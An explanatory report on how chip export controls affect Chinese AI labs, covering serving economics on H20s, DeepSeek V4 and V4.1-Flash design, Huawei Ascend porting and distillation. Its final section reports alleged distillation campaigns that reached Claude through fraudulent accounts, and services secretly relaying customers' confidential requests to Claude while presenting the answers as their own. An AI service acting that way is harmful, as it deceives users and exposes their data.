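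Agents running on H20s need far more chips for prefill than for decode. The standard request in Wang and colleagues' tests has 64,000 tokens of context, 90 percent of it cached, and a 512-token answer. At that context length, an H20 node in LMSYS's two-node layout writes about 4,330 tokens a second, enough for 8.5 such answers. The system must first read about 6,400 new prompt tokens for each answer, or 54,000 a second in total. LMSYS's best prefill rate was 8,450 tokens a second per node, so every decode node would need more than six prefill nodes. The whole group would then write at most about 50 million tokens a day per node, an eighth of the headline figure. If an agent takes 20 such calls to finish a task, every eight chips could complete about 5,000 tasks a day.

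This estimate is rough, because real prompts vary and prefill runs slower on short pieces of text, but researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University also found that prefill takes most of the machines. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), they modelled 96 H20s serving one of Moonshot's internal models, using speeds they had measured. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and answers were 1,024 tokens. The best arrangement put nine groups of eight chips on prefill and three on decode, and it handled 2.11 requests a second, or about 182,000 a day. Splitting the groups evenly would have cut that by a third, because the slower stage limits the total.

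The researchers then replaced 32 of the H20s with H200s and sent them the longest prompts, which made up about half of all requests. Throughput rose by 54 percent. At equal cost the gain was only about 15 percent, because H200s are more expensive. But for a lab that can't buy as many chips as it wants, output per chip often matters more than cost. A chip with fast arithmetic is therefore especially valuable to a lab that already has many H20s, and Beijing's hold on H200 imports probably reduces Chinese labs' serving capacity by more than the number of chips alone would suggest.

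### Why the H20 nearly keeps up with a B300

In LMSYS's comparison, a single user got 271 tokens a second from a node of H20s and 383.7 from a node of B300s, or 1.42 times as many. But the B300's peak arithmetic speed is about 15 times the H20's when both chips run at 8 bits. The ratio is 45.6 when the B300 runs at 4 bits and the H20 at 8, since the H20 has no circuits for fast 4-bit arithmetic.

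The main reason is that decode for one user barely uses arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

With one user and 4-bit weights, decoding takes about four operations per byte fetched from memory. In the time it takes to fetch a byte, the H20 variant can do about 62 operations and the B300 can do several hundred. Memory bandwidth therefore limits both chips, and their decode speeds should differ by roughly the ratio of their bandwidths, 1.67.

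The measured gap is even smaller, partly because some of the work in each step does not speed up with faster memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed small models serving one user on each of four Nvidia chips. The slowest chip, the L4, reached 81 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, while the H100 reached 27 percent.

The two speeds do not come from matched tests either. The B300 result comes from LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026), whose instructions specify a 256-token prompt. The H20 result is the best from tests of nine prompt lengths and used a prompt of about 256,000 tokens. With a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 node produced 213 tokens a second, which would make the B300 1.8 times as fast. Both tests also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. The gain depends on how predictable the text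 is. The true ratio is probably between 1.4 and 2.

The H20 nearly matches the B300 when serving one user, but it falls behind in a busy service. Larger batches require more arithmetic for each byte of weights, and speculative decoding adds more because the large model must check the drafts for every user, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit long before the B300 does. SemiAnalysis' comparison omits the H20 but includes the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic throughput. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* reports that an H200 serving V4-Pro produced about 270 to 280 tokens a second while each user received 29. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* reports 988 for the B300 at 38 tokens a second per user, and 5,266 with speculative decoding. Some of the difference arises because the H200 ran 8-bit weights and the B300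 ran 4-bit ones, but the B300 still produced at least three and a half times as much per chip while replying faster to each user.

A lab with H20s can give an individual customer a fast, modern service, but it can serve far fewer customers than a lab with B300s.

### Which uses get the chips

A lab must also divide its chip time among training its next model, running research experiments, answering paid API requests, serving subscribers and offering free chat. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's 2025 account of a daily shift between these uses, in which all the nodes in its inference system served users at the daytime peak and some moved to research and training at night. DeepSeek's V4 report describes a scheduler that can interrupt any running task on the company's cluster to make room for a more urgent one.

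If a lab with too few chips does not choose which requests to serve, some fail more or less at random. When DeepSeek compared V4 with rival models, it left some results blank because the APIs for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 were too busy to answer. It also left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 out of the long-context tests because that API failed on a large share of the queries.

Suppose instead that the lab tries to get the most value from a fixed number of chip-hours. It can move one hour from free chat to the paid API whenever the hour is worth more there, and it can keep making such swaps until none of them helps. At that point the last hour spent on each use that still gets chips is worth about the same amount. Call this amount λ. Any use that the lab has dropped would be worth less than λ even for its first hour. So the lab serves a use only if its value per chip-hour exceeds that of the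 best use it displaces:

(value per token) × (tokens per chip-hour) > λ

Dividing λ by the tokens per chip-hour measured above gives the lowest price per token at which a use is worth serving. The next table lists this price for output tokens, with λ at $2 an hour, a plausible rent for an older chip, and at $5.

| Way of serving V4-Pro on H20s | Million output tokens per chip-hour | Break-even price per million, λ = $2 | Break-even price per million, λ = $5 |
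| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4K context, 32 requests per chip | 2.53 | $0.79 | $1.98 |
| 1M context, 4 requests per chip | 0.64 | $3.13 | $7.83 |
| One user on a whole node | 0.12 | $16.40 | $41.00 |

These prices cover only decode. They leave out prefill, idle hours, staff and profit, so real prices should be higher.

Some uses of chips are valuable even though they bring in no immediate revenue. A lab's future sales may depend on a training run, and free users may become subscribers or make a model well known. The lab has to guess what these uses are worth and apply the rule to its guesses.

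Chip-hours are not fully interchangeable. An H20 is a poor chip for training, so taking one off free chat does little to help train the next model. Each group of chips has its own λ, which depends on the other work those chips can do. Chips with high arithmetic throughput are useful for both training and prefill (reading prompts), so prefill competes with training more directly than writing answers does.

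Export controls affect this calculation through λ. A lab that can rent chips freely has little reason to turn away work worth $10 per chip-hour when another chip costs about $4 an hour. It will rent more, and over time its λ should fall towards the market rent. In the spring of 2026 that adjustment was slow even for American companies, because suppliers had few chips to offer. A constrained lab can't legally rent large numbers of the best chips, so its λ can stay well above the market rent for years, and it has to turn away more valuable work than an American lab does.

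### What goes first

If λ rises, the uses that earn least per chip-hour should be cut first, and free chat earns nothing directly. In its 2025 account, DeepSeek calculated what its inference service would have earned in a day if it had charged for every token at the price of R1, its reasoning model at the time. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the total was $562,027, or about $13 per chip-hour, against $87,072 for renting the chips at $2 an hour. Actual revenue was lower, partly because the website and app were free.

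A lab can spend less compute on free users without turning them away by putting them in large, slow batches or giving them a smaller model. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, V4-Flash reaches about 2.7 times V4-Pro's peak decode output on the same chips with a 64,000-token context. The lab can also serve free users at night, when λ is low because demand has fallen. DeepSeek discounted its API at night for the same reason. A lab is therefore likely to give free users a smaller model and slower replies first, then tighten their limits, and end free access last.

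Flat-fee subscriptions become a problem only when some customers use far more than others. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and generates a million tokens in short conversations uses about 0.4 chip-hours of decoding, so the lab earns around $50 per chip-hour. If an agent generates 100 million tokens on the same subscription, the lab earns about 50 cents per chip-hour, which is less than the cost of renting the chip. The rule predicts that labs will cap heavy subscribers or start charging them by the token.

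Very long contexts should also become expensive early, mostly because of prefill. LMSYS needed 43.7 seconds on four nodes, or about 1,400 chip-seconds, to read a million-token prompt. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 6 chip-seconds. At λ = $5, the reading alone costs nearly $2. If the customer resends the same million tokens while they are still cached, most of that cost disappears. The rule therefore predicts a high price for new input and a low one for repeated input. In early 2025, DeepSeek already charged $0.55 per million new input tokens for R1 and $0.14 per million cached ones.

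Very fast replies take the most H20 time per token, about 20 times as much for decoding as slow ones. A user who wants an answer at several times reading speed therefore displaces many users who would accept a slower one, so a constrained lab should charge a large premium for very fast replies or not offer them.

Almost any single decision can fit the rule, because a lab's estimate of value is private. A lab that keeps its free chat may simply value free users highly. The order in which labs cut services is easier to check, using the price rises and usage limits of 2026. If labs short of chips restricted ordinary paid API requests while keeping free million-token chats open, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

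## Model designs that need less compute per token

A lab that can't get more chips can still change the model it runs on them. In the formula for memory traffic per token, P/B + K, smaller weights lower P, and a smaller KV cache lowers K and leaves room for a larger batch B. Prefill speed depends mostly on arithmetic, so prefill gets faster if each prompt token needs fewer operations. DeepSeek has described such changes in detail in two technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4* covers the models it released in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers the model it put into service that September.

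### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model the feed-forward block consists of many small networks, the experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Every layer of V4-Pro has 385 experts. One of them works on every token, and a small router network scores the other 384 and picks six:

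output = shared expert(x) + sum over the six chosen experts of (router weight × expert(x))

Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts hold 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer, or 28 billion parameters. Attention and the remaining parts bring the total to 49 billion. At two operations per parameter, processing a token takes about 98 billion operations, compared with 3.2 trillion if it used the whole model.

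A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic and memory traffic but not memory capacity. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. A large model's experts also sit on many chips, and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek calculates that processing one token in one expert takes about 132 million operations but moves only about 21 kilobytes between chips. A chip therefore needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second it performs. For an H20 that is about 50 gigabytes per second, a small part of the 900 that its links to neighbouring chips provide. The margin is much smaller when a lab spreads the experts over several machines, because the network between machines is slower.

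Routing also makes training less stable. DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in V4's training error and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. One remedy slows training by about 20 percent, so the software turns it on only after a jump and later turns it off.

### Compressing the context

For each new token, attention produces a query, a list of numbers that the chip compares with the stored keys of earlier tokens. With a million tokens of context, ordinary attention makes a million comparisons for each new token, and many attention heads in every layer repeat this work. V4 instead uses two methods that need less compute, in alternating layers.

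Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) has three steps. It merges every four tokens into one cache entry, a weighted average of those tokens and the four before them, with weights that the model learns. A small scoring network, the indexer, then compares the current token with every merged entry:

score = sum over 64 heads of (head weight × max(0, query · key))

Finally, full attention reads only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores, plus the 128 most recent tokens, uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the indexer scores 250,000 entries and attention reads less than half a percent of them.

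Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. It keeps the same uncompressed window of 128 tokens.

The published dimensions of V4-Pro give the size of its cache. Each entry is a list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value, and it takes 576 bytes, with most numbers stored at 8 bits. CSA adds a 64-byte key for the indexer. Each CSA entry covers four tokens, so a CSA layer needs 160 bytes per token, while an HCA layer needs only 4.5. The average is about 82 bytes per token in each layer, or 5 kilobytes per token for the whole model. A common older design takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. A million-token conversation therefore needs about 5 gigabytes, compared with about 250 for a model of the same depth with the older design.

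DeepSeek compares the V4 models with V3.2, its previous model, which already used an indexer but did not merge tokens. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs an estimated 27 percent of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10 percent of its KV cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the arithmetic and 7 percent of the cache. But on a short prompt, attention takes little compute, and V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, so it probably needs more arithmetic per token than V3.2.

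The compression's effect on quality is harder to isolate, because DeepSeek also changed the training data and much else. In a test of retrieving details from earlier in a conversation, V4's accuracy held steady up to 128,000 tokens and then fell. At a million tokens V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. The drop could come from merging, from the indexer picking the wrong entries, or from the difficulty any model has with long contexts.

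Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, point to two drawbacks of these methods. An indexer that scans the whole context gets slower as the context grows, so the method reduces the extra compute that longer contexts need but doesn't eliminate it. Irregular reads from the cache are also no faster without specially written software. A lab that uses several kinds of chips has to write that software more than once.

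### Four-bit weights

V4 stores its expert weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. Each weight is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of 32 weights. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.04 becomes 3/64, or about 0.047. Including the shared scales, each weight takes 4.25 bits.

Rounding this coarse can damage a model trained only at higher precision, so DeepSeek includes the rounding in the last stage of training, a method called quantization-aware training. The software keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight. At each step it runs the model with the weights rounded to 4 bits, then adjusts the master copy as if the rounding had not happened. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

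Storing the experts' weights in 4 bits instead of 8 nearly halves their memory use and memory traffic. It does not speed up arithmetic, because today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. This suits the H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth and no fast 4-bit circuits.

There is little public evidence on the loss of quality. The LMSYS engineers' 4-bit configuration only just passed their test of school maths, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on long agent tasks. DeepSeek acknowledges one compromise, in the indexer, where the chip has to multiply the 4-bit numbers directly. It chose MXFP4 because more kinds of chips support it, although other formats were more accurate in its experiments.

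### Drafting several tokens at once

In speculative decoding the large model checks a small model's drafts in one pass, keeps them up to the first one it rejects, and then supplies one token of its own. If it accepts each draft with probability p, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + p + p² + … + p^k

With five drafts and p = 0.8, a pass yields about 3.7 tokens instead of one. With p = 0.5, it yields about two. The quality of the text doesn't change, because the large model's own probabilities determine which drafts are accepted.

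A pass with five draft tokens processes six tokens in total, so the chip does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic for each token it keeps at p = 0.8, and about three times as much at p = 0.5. The extra arithmetic has little effect on a lightly loaded chip, but on a busy one it takes capacity from other users.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced the version of speculative decoding that V4.1-Flash uses. Three small layers draft five tokens in a single pass, and another component estimates how likely the large model is to accept each one. A scheduler combines these estimates with measurements of the chip's speed to decide how many tokens to check. If each token has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, all five survive only 3 percent of the time, so a busy server does better to skip checking the fifth. The scheduler matters most on chips with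 little spare arithmetic capacity, such as the H20.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for agents. Their prompts are long, and prefill for them occupies most of a lab's H20s. The model has 552 billion ordinary parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, but it uses 8 billion of them for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it writes. V4-Flash uses 13 billion for either kind of token. An H20 at peak speed would take about 0.33 seconds to read the landlord's 1,000-token letter with V4-Pro and 0.05 seconds with V4.1-Flash.

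The saving in prefill comes from splitting the model's 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. Prompt tokens go through the encoder only. The decoder still needs a KV cache for the prompt, so one of its layers computes the entries directly from the encoder's final output, and the other decoder layers share them. Each layer also keeps its own record of the last 128 tokens, which means that the end of the prompt does have to pass through the decoder. For a prompt of N tokens, the work is

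20 × N + 20 × 128 layer steps, instead of 40 × N

For a prompt of 100,000 tokens that is almost exactly half.

Each layer's window depends on the windows of the layers below it, so an exact result would require running the last 2,560 prompt tokens through the decoder. DeepSeek accepted an approximation that runs only 128. It simulated this shortcut during training so that the model would adapt to it, and found the effect on quality negligible. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* still warns that the shortcut may cause failures in situations that DeepSeek's tests did not cover.

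The KV cache shrank again, mainly because layers now share it. Only four layers produce cache entries of their own for the full context. Three of them are in the encoder, where each entry covers two tokens, and one is in the decoder, where each entry covers one. That makes 2.5 entries per token. Stored in 4 bits, an entry takes 288 bytes and its indexer key 68, so the whole cache takes

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

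A million-token conversation fits in less than a gigabyte, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. Most layers also reuse the indexer's choices from an earlier layer. In the decoder, one layer scans the full context and selects up to 16,384 candidate positions, and later layers search only those, so each output token takes only a quarter more arithmetic with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. This addresses much of the complaint about indexers that scan the full context, although one decoder layer still does.

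DeepSeek also shrank the cache it stores on disk between an agent's calls to an eighth of the size of V4-Flash's. It keeps this copy for at least 72 hours, so the model does not have to process an agent's files again when the agent returns the next day.

Another 196 billion parameters are in Engram, a set of lookup tables for short sequences of words. For each token, the software takes the last two, three and four tokens, uses a fixed rule to turn each sequence into table positions, and fetches the numbers stored there. It reads one row from each of 48 tables, which have about 16 million rows each, for a total of about 12 kilobytes per token. The tables can stay in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and easier to buy than the high-bandwidth memory on an AI chip. The rule uses only the text, so the software can fetch the rows before the chip needs them. Engram lets a constrained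 lab add parameters without adding AI chips, at least for knowledge that depends on recognising a phrase.

### What a small model keeps and loses

V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters. Both models had the same kind of training, including a distillation stage that merged more than ten specialist models into one, so most of the difference between them comes from size. The table shows the percentages DeepSeek measured with reasoning switched off and at its maximum.

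| Test | V4-Flash, no reasoning | V4-Flash, maximum | V4-Pro, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT (contest maths) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 71.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| SWE Verified (fixing software bugs) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (harder command-line tasks) | 49.1 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 57.9 |

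The small model nearly matches the larger one in maths and science if it can write out a long chain of reasoning first, and it comes close on ordinary bug fixes. It falls well behind on harder agent tasks. On factual questions the gap stays wide however long it reasons, because a model can't work out the date of an obscure event it never stored the way it can work out a proof.

Longer reasoning offsets some of the saving. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, V4-Flash produced about 2.7 times as many tokens per chip as V4-Pro, so a lab would use less chip time running V4-Pro if V4-Flash needed more than 2.7 times as many tokens to reach the same answer. In DeepSeek's tests of V4.1-Flash, raising the reasoning setting from 25 to 100 lifted the average score on eight difficult benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and took about two and a half times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came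 by a setting between 60 and 80, at less than half of the maximum token count.

V4.1-Flash narrows the gap in both weak areas but does not close it. Before the final training stages, it answered 42.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash and 55.2 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not separate Engram's contribution from that of the larger model and the new training data. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 percent, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74.0 and ahead of V4-Pro at 62.7. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2 percent, compared with 51.8 for Opus 5 and 12.4 for V4-Pro.

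DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It writes that V4.1-Flash can complete more than 95 percent of real-world tasks but still trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest ones. It also credits the gains from the last stages of training almost entirely to better practice tasks. The new architecture reduced the compute needed to run the model, but much of the model's skill came from sources other than the architecture.

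### Running on Huawei's chips

These designs depend on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Most developers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and CUDA code does not run on Huawei's Ascend processors. A lab that wants to use both Nvidia and Ascend chips has to write and tune each kernel twice.

DeepSeek started with the mixture-of-experts kernel, which it tested on Nvidia and Ascend chips for V4. The kernel splits the experts into small groups. While the chip computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one, so the arithmetic units rarely wait for the network. The kernel ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good conventional version on general work, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick replies mattered. Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*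 that Huawei announced "full support" for V4 on Ascend when DeepSeek released the model in April.

The September libraries extended this work to the rest of the model. Shan and Patel list Ascend versions of DeepSeek's code for matrix multiplication, attention, communication between experts and the selection of cache entries. They also list TileLang, a language for writing kernels that leaves much of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. The design of V4.1-Flash probably made the move to Ascend easier, because most of its layers run on only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode, so engineers have fewer programs to tune for each chip.

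Variation in the hardware makes tuning harder, because software that suits one variant of a chip may run less well on another. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950, with different numbers of cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes. Only some of the chips and memory stacks come out of the factory at full specification, and Huawei sells the rest by pairing weaker memory with weaker processors.

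On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program that serves its models to customers. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepInfer already handles large volumes of V4.1-Flash traffic on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek calculated that each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. That is more than the $13 it calculated for its R1 model on Nvidia chips in early 2025, but both are the company's own figures, and neither accounts for the cost of the chips and their power.

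The published version covers less than the system DeepSeek runs. It supports only one model and only offline work, where no user is waiting. The earnings figure comes from the 950DT, the Ascend with faster memory, which is only a small part of Huawei's expected output this year. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. DeepSeek may have included them for foreign users of its open models, or for machines it rents abroad.

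### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

Many commentators argue that the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that researchers in China, "because they are limited in compute, also come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang had a commercial interest in this argument because he wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell there. Gordon says more cautiously that the controls "may have helped" Chinese developers learn to work with scarce processing power.

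DeepSeek reports that its cache per token shrank 437-fold between its first model and V4.1-Flash. The whole reduction came after export controls began in October 2022, which is consistent with compute scarcity having driven it. But DeepSeek released its first language models after that date, so there is no earlier record to compare. Agents also spread during this period, which gave every lab a reason to reduce the resources that long contexts need.

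Policy papers do little to settle whether chip scarcity led labs to more efficient designs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) asserts that hardware limits forced Chinese developers into efficient methods. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But chipmakers are a poor guide to labs that lack chips, because a ban on foreign chips gives domestic chipmakers new customers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's use of the H800 for V3 and R1 as an adjustment to the rules, but the H800 was weaker than the H100 only in its chip-to-chip links. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "constraints breeding creativity" among the possible side effects that researchers still need to investigate.

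DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already blaming the chip embargo in 2024, but the company's technical reports give a broader reason for its new designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the cost of agents to prefill arithmetic, the capacity of fast memory and disks, and the speed of moving data between them. An American lab with as much demand as it could serve would face the same problems.

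American companies developed many of these methods first. Google researchers published the modern form of mixture of experts in 2017. DeepSeek credits the idea for V4.1-Flash's encoder-decoder split to YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek also adapted its 4-bit cache format from one by Nvidia. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models stored their expert weights in 4 bits in August 2025, eight months before V4 appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about the design of their main models, so Chinese labs may look more distinctive than they are because they describe their work.

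Scarcity can also slow the search for better methods. Most ideas for a new architecture fail, and finding the ones that work takes many experimental training runs, which compete with paying customers for the same chips.

Export controls probably shaped some specific choices. DeepSeek picked a less accurate number format so that its models would run on more kinds of chips, and it wrote its main kernels twice. Its close attention to memory also suits chips with slow arithmetic and limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory, though every lab gains from a smaller cache. Export controls aren't needed to explain why mixture of experts, sparse attention and speculative decoding exist, but they gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to push these methods further and make them work on Huawei's hardware.

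Even if scarcity did lead to these more efficient designs, they would not necessarily ease the shortage. If compute per token falls to 27 percent of its previous level, total compute falls only if customers use less than 3.7 times as many tokens. Usage on OpenRouter grew by twice that factor in the year to April 2026. Cheaper tokens are one cause of such growth, and DeepSeek also uses some of the compute it saves. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning each time the user sent a new message, while V4 keeps all of it during agent work because a longer context now takes less compute.

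American labs can also adopt DeepSeek's compute-saving designs, because DeepSeek publishes its weights, methods and much of its code. If a new design doubles the number of tokens every chip can serve, a company with ten times as many chips as another still serves ten times as many tokens.

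## Distillation as a substitute for training compute

A lab that is short of chips can also save training compute through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Large developers routinely distill their own models, often to make smaller and cheaper versions. However, American companies and the US government accuse some Chinese labs of using American models as teachers without permission.

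### Teacher and student inside one lab

When a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a student model is answering the tenant with the landlord's letter and has written "You must reply by 14". It gives "July" a probability of 0.6, "June" 0.3 and "days" 0.1. A stronger teacher gives "June" 0.69, "July" 0.3 and "days" 0.01. Distillation measures the difference between the two lists and adjusts the student to reduce it. DeepSeek's measure is the reverse KL divergence:

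difference = sum over all tokens t of student(t) × log(student(t) / teacher(t))

With natural logarithms, "July" adds 0.42, "days" adds 0.23 and "June" subtracts 0.25, for a total of 0.40. The total would be zero if the lists matched. "Days" adds a lot for a token that the student rarely chooses, because the teacher almost never chooses it. The measure therefore penalises the student mostly for writing things the teacher wouldn't write. The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might have written.

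*DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek used this measure in the last phase of training, after the larger model had learned from 33 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for fields such as maths, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. For tasks that a program can't check, the model itself graded the attempts against a written rubric, so DeepSeek needed few human judgements.

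A single student then learned from more than ten specialists. Its training minimised

loss = sum over specialists i of w(i) × difference(student, specialist i)

where w(i) is the importance DeepSeek gave to each specialist. This is on-policy distillation, which means that the student writes the answers and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given at each point. The student gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes, and answers written by a teacher would contain few of those. DeepSeek used to train a single model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks at this point. It dropped that step entirely, and reports that distillation avoids the loss of skill that mixed training often causes.

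Distillation saves compute because the student learns more from each answer. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt usually earns one score, and the model needs many attempts to learn which choices mattered. In distillation, a teacher supplies a correction for each of the 10,000 tokens. The long search for good behaviour still uses compute, but only the specialist models have to do it, and a lab can train those one after another on whatever chips are free.

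Merging the specialists takes some compute too. Suppose the student writes a million practice answers of 10,000 tokens each. At the speeds LMSYS measured for V4-Pro on H20s, generating the answers takes about 4,000 chip-hours, and having the specialists read them takes another 2,600. Updating the student takes perhaps three times as many chip-hours as the reading. The whole merge would take 2,000 H20s about seven hours. That is very little compared with the first phase of training, which covers 3,300 times as many tokens, and probably little compared with the reinforcement learning of ten specialists.

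DeepSeek even spent extra compute here to make training more stable. A shortcut that uses only the token the student wrote takes less compute, but its estimates are noisy and often make training unstable. DeepSeek instead compares the full lists of probabilities, which have more than 100,000 entries each. At two bytes per entry, the lists for the 10 billion tokens above would fill two petabytes. DeepSeek therefore stores each specialist's last internal result, about 7,000 numbers per token for a model of V4-Pro's size, and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

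Generating practice answers is the same kind of work as serving customers, so a lab can do it on chips that customers aren't using. DeepSeek's system logs every token, so an interrupted answer can resume later. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would waste compute and bias the training toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

### Learning from a rival's model

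An API normally returns text without the full list of probabilities, so nobody outside Anthropic can compute the formula above with Claude as the teacher. A rival can still collect Claude's answers and train a student to predict them token by token. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists this as the everyday, rather than technical, meaning of distillation. The rival's model can also grade the student's attempts, write practice tasks or clean up existing data. A lab may use a great many tokens this way to produce a small amount of good training text.

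In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, in breach of its terms and its ban on sales to China. It said the labs reached Claude through resellers who spread the traffic over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

DeepSeek collected Claude's step-by-step reasoning, used the model as a grader, and had it write answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot focused on agents, coding and computer vision. MiniMax, by far the largest user, wanted agent coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

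Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what the other American developers disclosed that month. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Google's threat researchers reported that similar attempts against Gemini had increased over the past year. Microsoft had seen people it linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API as early as 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

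The reported numbers then grew quickly. In a 10 June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives higher figures and names more companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

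| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Anthropic's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February | February |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February | February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | September |
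| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The five September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic made all the attributions itself, using account data, network addresses and payment patterns, with help from industry partners in some cases. It competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls. Outsiders can't check the evidence, though it seems unlikely that Anthropic invented such specific counts.

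The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping some of the exchanges for training. The requests included confidential company documents and passwords. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

Thirty thousand requests a day is too few to add meaningful serving capacity for a lab short of chips. In the simulation by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, 96 H20s handled about 182,000 requests a day, so 30,000 would occupy about 16 chips. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need several times as many, which is still a tiny cluster. Moonshot more likely wanted the answers for training, or to give some customers better answers than Kimi could write.

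### The accusation against Kimi K3

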